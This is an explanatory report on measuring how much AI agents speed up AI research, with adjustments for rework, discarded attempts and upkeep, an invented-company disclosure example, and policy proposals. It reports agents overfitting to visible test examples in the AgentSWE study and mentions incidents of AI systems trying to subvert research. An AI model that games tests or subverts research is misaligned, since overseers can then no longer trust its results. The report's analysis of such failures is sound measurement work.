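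### Evidence that agents run faulty experiments

Experiments can go wrong in their execution, in their design or in the choice of what to test. Agents seem to have improved most at execution. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI model can reproduce a published paper's results from the original code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. This is good evidence that agents can run an experiment correctly when the code exists and the correct result is already known.

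AI systems do less well when they have to build something new and judge for themselves whether it works. The AgentSWE study gave AI systems 25 tasks that involved building other agents. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) reports that 20 of the 50 attempts scored zero. Some failed to run, which would usually be obvious in a research setting. Others fitted the examples too closely. Systems that scored above 90 points on the examples averaged 9.9 on tests they had not seen.

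The second kind of failure distorts a count of usable runs more, because a researcher who looks only at the examples would record a positive result. That 40% of attempts scored zero suggests that a team should keep some test data hidden from its agents. The figure is not an estimate of how often experiments at an AI company are invalid, since companies choose their own tasks and people supervise the agents.

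METR's latest evaluations also point to strong execution and weaker design. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's main measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, so the model still fails half the time on tasks of that length. A researcher can discard a failed attempt and try again if the failure is easy to detect, but in an experiment with no known answer, the failure may be mistaken for a result.

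METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task much closer to planning an experiment. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent could run such an evaluation without bugs and still produce nothing worth keeping, so a low rate of invalid runs would not by itself show that a team was getting more done.

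Anthropic tested whether AI models could suggest better next steps than researchers had chosen. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, gave various models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the outcome of the session, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. An agent might therefore help a researcher avoid some pointless experiments, but a researcher who always followed its advice would also abandon good ideas.

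### Measuring the result instead of the runs

Researchers can avoid much of the sorting by measuring what the research achieved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

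Debugging and failed attempts took some of those hours, so the 1.8 already accounts for them. Everyone had the same task, so participants could not withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, as developers did in METR's earlier trial. But the pilot compared two AI models and had no group without AI. It also ended after eight hours, too soon to show how much upkeep the faster scripts would need.

METR's assessment of Anthropic measured progress across the whole company by how quickly its models improved on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks. It found that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Invalid runs, needless repeats and changes reverted before a model is finished don't improve the model, so the estimate excludes them without anyone having to count them. The estimate includes upkeep only partly, because technical debt in today's training code may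 slow down work on future models.

The problem with this kind of measure is that models can improve faster for reasons other than AI assistance. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, but also notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that part of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration is clearer once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

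A net coding speedup does not by itself amount to a research speedup, because progress also depends on computing power and good ideas. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling the overall pace of progress would require speeding up researchers' work roughly fivefold.

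## Reporting an adjusted figure and checking someone else's

Two analysts can start from the same records and publish quite different net speedups, perhaps because only one of them counts discarded attempts, or because they stop counting repairs on different dates. Readers can compare such figures only if each analyst explains how they got theirs. These steps suit a single team as well as a whole company:

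1. **Name the unit of output and the comparison group.** The unit might be a merged change that is still in place after 180 days, or a usable experiment. The comparison group might be similar tasks that people did by hand in the same months. A company that no longer has any can use its own work from before it adopted agents.
2. **Publish the gross speedup beside the net one.** Readers can then see how much the deductions matter, and replace any they disagree with.
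3. **List each deduction with its source.** Hours from a log deserve more trust than hours from a survey. If the analyst could not measure a cost, the list should give the assumption used instead.
4. **Give a range across defensible choices.** Repeat the calculation with other reasonable rules, publish the highest and lowest results, and name the choice that makes the most difference.
5. **Revise the figure after 30, 90 and 180 days.** Some faults take months to appear, so the first figure will be incomplete.

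The range in step 4 is separate from a confidence interval, which usually allows only for chance. Rahman and colleagues re-ran the designs of five studies of agents' code on their own data, and changing a single choice altered the result of each. They also cite an analysis that tried 3,072 combinations of reasonable choices on an older software study. At most six of them (fewer than 0.2%) reproduced the published result.

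### A disclosure from an invented AI developer

Suppose an AI developer called Larkfield wants to publish a figure for how much AI speeds up changes to its training code. It takes tasks from its existing backlog, so that nobody can hold back the ones where AI helps most, and randomly chooses which ones people do without AI. It follows 100 kept changes made with AI and 100 made without it, each for 180 days. The table gives average human hours per kept change, and Larkfield reports its computing costs separately.

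| Costs counted so far | Without AI | With AI | Speedup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (the gross figure) | 12 | 4 | 3.00 | Time logs |
| Plus review | 14 | 7 | 2.00 | Time sampling |
| Plus discarded attempts | 16 | 10 | 1.60 | Task records and agent logs |
| Plus rework | 18 | 13 | 1.38 | Repair hours, traced to the original change |
| Plus upkeep | 22 | 15 to 21 | 1.05 to 1.47 | Without AI, an old staff survey; with AI, an assumption |

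Larkfield can't measure the upkeep of AI-assisted changes, because its engineers record their hours by project and not by the code that slowed them down. A survey from before Larkfield adopted agents put the upkeep of a manual change at 4 hours. Larkfield assumes that an AI-assisted change needs between half and twice that, or 2 to 8 hours.

Larkfield's measured speedup of 1.38 also depends on which later changes count as rework. If Larkfield counts only repairs that developers linked to a bug report, rework falls to 1.5 hours without AI and 2 hours with AI, and the speedup is 1.46. If it counts every later change that doesn't add a feature, rework rises to 3 hours without AI and 5 hours with AI, and the speedup is 1.27.

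| | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Measured costs only | 1.38 | 1.27 to 1.46 |
| With an allowance for upkeep | 1.29 | 1.00 to 1.54 |

Allowing for the missing measurement makes the range almost three times as wide. Larkfield could otherwise have said that AI saved time under either rule for counting rework, but with the wider range it can't rule out that AI saved no time.

The central figure in the second row assumes 4 hours of upkeep for each version, so leaving upkeep out would not be neutral.

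### Revising the figure as rework appears

National statisticians routinely publish figures before their data are complete. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) releases its first estimate of economic growth about 30 days after each quarter ends and revises it at about 60 and 90 days. It publishes personal income for each state after about 90 days and revises it after about 180. It then updates its figures annually, and more thoroughly about every five years. BEA (2026) explains that the most complete data, such as tax records, can take years to arrive, and that waiting for them would make an estimate much less useful. Between 2000 and 2024, the 90-day estimate of growth differed from the first by an average of 0.52 percentage points.

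Larkfield could follow a similar calendar, counting the days from each merge. Its speedup before upkeep would then change as developers found more faults:

| Days after merge | Rework without AI | Rework with AI | Speedup before upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.0 hour | 1.0 hour | 1.55 |
| 90 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.47 |
| 180 | 2.0 hours | 3.0 hours | 1.38 |

If the figure falls like this for every batch of changes, readers will learn to distrust the first figure reported. BEA estimates the data it is missing. According to BEA (2015), historical trends supplied about 14% of its first estimate of GDP, and early survey results still subject to revision supplied another 45%. BEA also published a technical note on its assumptions. Larkfield could likewise forecast the rework still to come and label it as a forecast.

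Past revisions also show how far a new figure is likely to move. In an example from BEA (2021), the average revision to growth between the first and second estimates was 0.10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.63. The 90% range is 0.10 ± 1.645 × 0.63, so the second estimate will probably be between 0.94 points lower and 1.14 points higher than the first.

Suppose the speedups for Larkfield's earlier batches fell by an average of 0.15 between day 30 and day 180, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A speedup of 1.55 at day 30 will then probably be between 1.32 and 1.48 at day 180. Publishing 1.40 with that range as the first estimate would be better than publishing 1.55 and expecting to lower it. This assumes that new batches behave like old ones. A company with only a few earlier batches, or one that has just switched to a different agent, should allow for a wider range.

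Changes of method need different treatment from new data. BEA usually saves new methods and definitions for its annual and five-yearly updates, and BEA (2023) says the annual updates generally cover at least the five most recent years. If Larkfield adopts a narrower definition of rework, it should recalculate its older figures too. Otherwise its speedup would appear to rise from one quarter to the next only because the definition had changed.

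### How the figures can mislead

Once a churn or rework figure affects bonuses or regulation, people have a reason to improve the figure without improving the work. But many habits that distort these figures are innocent, so a suspicious pattern justifies checking more records but doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

Developers can remove early rewrites from the main history by combining commits. Suppose a developer pushes 400 lines on Monday and replaces 100 of them by Friday, which is 25% churn. If the developer combines the week's commits into one before merging, the main history shows 400 new lines and no rewriting. Many teams do this only to keep the history readable. An outside checker would see fewer, larger commits and a sudden drop in churn, without a matching drop in hours. GitHub normally keeps the separate commits on each pull request's page, so the checker could detect the change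 by comparing random samples of pull requests from before and after the drop. If developers combine commits before they open the pull request, the checker needs the agents' session logs instead.

A team can also keep churn low by leaving bad code alone. Suppose a team adds 10,000 lines and repairing the known faults would change 600 of them. Churn is 6% if developers make the repairs within two weeks and zero if they wait until day 15. If they wait, a checker who plots later changes by the age of the code would see a jump just after the two-week window closes. If they never make the repairs, there will be no jump, but bug reports will accumulate. Bug reports, including those the team closed without changing anything, are therefore the records to sample, because they show when somebody first noticed each fault and whether anyone repaired it.

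Refactoring changes recent lines too, so a manager who rewards low churn may discourage useful work. Developers at the online shop might add the yen as another special case in eleven files because switching to a table of currencies would mean rewriting new code. The checker would see less moved code, more duplication and more hours for similar features. To find out why the developers avoided refactoring, the checker could read a sample of refactoring proposals that the team rejected or never started, and interview a few developers, since people often drop such ideas without writing anything down. Reporting corrective maintenance separately from other changes removes much of the incentive to avoid refactoring.

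Repairs can also move to another team. If Larkfield's infrastructure engineers fixed the researchers' code and the disclosure covered only the researchers' hours, it would omit the rework and the reported speedup would go back up to 1.60. A checker would see the researchers' repair hours fall while the other team's rose. The checker can expose this by sampling bug fixes from the whole company, including contractors, and tracing each one to the change that introduced the fault. If agents do the repairs, the extra work will show up in the computing bill.

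Reporting only merged work hides discarded attempts. It would also raise Larkfield's speedup to 1.60, because the company keeps 87.5% of its manual attempts but only 70% of those made with AI. The checker would see a lot of agent activity for the amount of merged code. A sample of merged changes can't expose the problem, so the checker should draw a random sample from a complete list of agent sessions and find out what happened to each one. If a company says it discards 10% of its sessions but actually discards 30%, a sample of 50 will contain about 15 discarded sessions. If the 10% figure were correct, the chance of finding more than ten would be below 1%.

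In each case the checker, not the company, should choose the sample. The checker also needs to confirm that the list of sessions is complete, for example by comparing their total computing time with the total bill.

Some companies may prefer to report a low speedup. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how much they have automated for fear of government intervention. A company could do this by counting planned refactoring as rework, or by deducting upkeep only from AI-assisted work, which can make a gain look like a loss. To catch this, a checker can apply the same rules to work done with and without AI, and ask for the records behind a sample of the deductions.

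### What published proposals ask for

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Several would capture some of the costs that a net speedup deducts:

| Proposed metric | What it would record | What is missing for a net speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Shares of time spent on different activities, including reviewing and debugging AI output | Whether the team kept the work; a separate category for upkeep |
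| Defects in AI output | The share of outputs with defects, their severity and the time until discovery | Hours of repair; the same data for human work |
| Staff surveys | Hours saved and speed gained on each kind of task | Faults that nobody has found yet |
| Use of computing power | Amounts used for training, experiments, agents and other purposes | Which runs were invalid or discarded |
| Computing's share of research spending | Spending on computing divided by total research spending | Whether the spending was useful; waste also raises the share |

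The defect metric comes closest to measuring rework. Companies would randomly sample pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of how training runs were monitored, and record what kind of review each had received. To get a rework figure, a company could also record the hours spent on repairs and sample human work in the same way. It would need to know which code came from AI, and Chan and colleagues mention a standard Cursor has proposed for labelling it.

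None of the 14 metrics deducts discarded work or upkeep. The two closest to measuring rework cover researchers' time and defects, and Chan and colleagues include neither among the metrics they consider promising for confidential reporting to governments. The metrics they do include cover computing use, computing's share of spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research.

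In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. It also asked Congress for mandatory national rules that include shared measures of this progress. Neither request mentions rework, discarded work or upkeep, and none of these has its own section in OpenAI's November report, which groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs.

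DiMolfetta reports on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Disclosures under it could help readers interpret a speedup, but correcting the speedup would still require data on later rework and technical debt.

Legislators have concentrated on safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress that would each have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. OpenAI lists the common elements of the laws in California, New York and Illinois as published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Neither set of shared provisions includes a speedup or rework figure.

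Auditors may nevertheless get access to some of the records a checker would need. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who already examines how people review agents' work could also count how much of that work the reviewers discard.

### Whether detailed adjustment is worth the trouble

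A full disclosure takes a lot of work. Each of Larkfield's manual changes took 5 hours more than an AI-assisted one, not counting upkeep, so the 100 manual changes took about 500 extra hours, or three months of one person's time. Tracing repairs and sampling people's time would add to that. Chan and colleagues consider figures on headcount and computing relatively straightforward for companies to collect, but of the metrics they recommend for tracking oversight, they expect the defect metric to take the most effort.

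Companies also have reasons to keep the details private. Chan and colleagues rate defect data as moderately to highly sensitive because it could reveal weak oversight. They rate data on the use of computing power as highly sensitive because it shows competitors how a company does research. OpenAI says it has to balance openness against security and the protection of proprietary information. Companies could report confidentially to a government, which would publish totals for the industry. But the totals can mislead if each company defines its categories differently, and outsiders couldn't check them.

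Detailed adjustment can also make a guess look precise. A headline of "1.38 times faster" seems more exact than "about three times faster at writing code", but Larkfield's full range is 1.00 to 1.54. The 180-day figure also comes late, and the company may have replaced the agent by then. Chan and colleagues point out that many of their metrics lag behind events, so there may be little time to intervene once they show a worrying trend.

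For some policy decisions, a simple trend may therefore work better. A regulator who wants to know whether automation is speeding up can follow a gross figure every month, as long as the company keeps counting the same way. Some trends don't depend on company records. Kinniment and colleagues, for example, test public models from outside the companies. Thresholds may also concern the pace of progress rather than the hours behind it. As Chan and colleagues describe it, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Counting repairs to individual changes would do little to show whether the company had reached it.

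But a gross trend can greatly exaggerate how fast the net gain is growing. Suppose a better agent halves the time Larkfield needs to write an AI-assisted change, from 4 hours to 2, and nothing else changes. The gross speedup doubles from 3 to 6. Because Larkfield keeps only 70% of its AI-assisted attempts, saving 2 hours per attempt saves about 2.9 hours per kept change, and the AI-assisted total before upkeep falls from 13 hours to about 10.1. The net speedup before upkeep rises only 28%, from about 1.4 to about 1.8. A regulator could see from the gross trend that AI was becoming more useful, but would badly overestimate how much.

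A company could limit the work by publishing the gross figure every month and calculating the net figure once a year from a random sample of changes. The annual sample would show whether the gap between the two figures was growing. Larkfield could also use the sample to estimate its largest unknown, by asking engineers to record the extra hours that a few dozen older changes caused them. Even a rough estimate of those hours would narrow the range more than a better rule for counting rework would.
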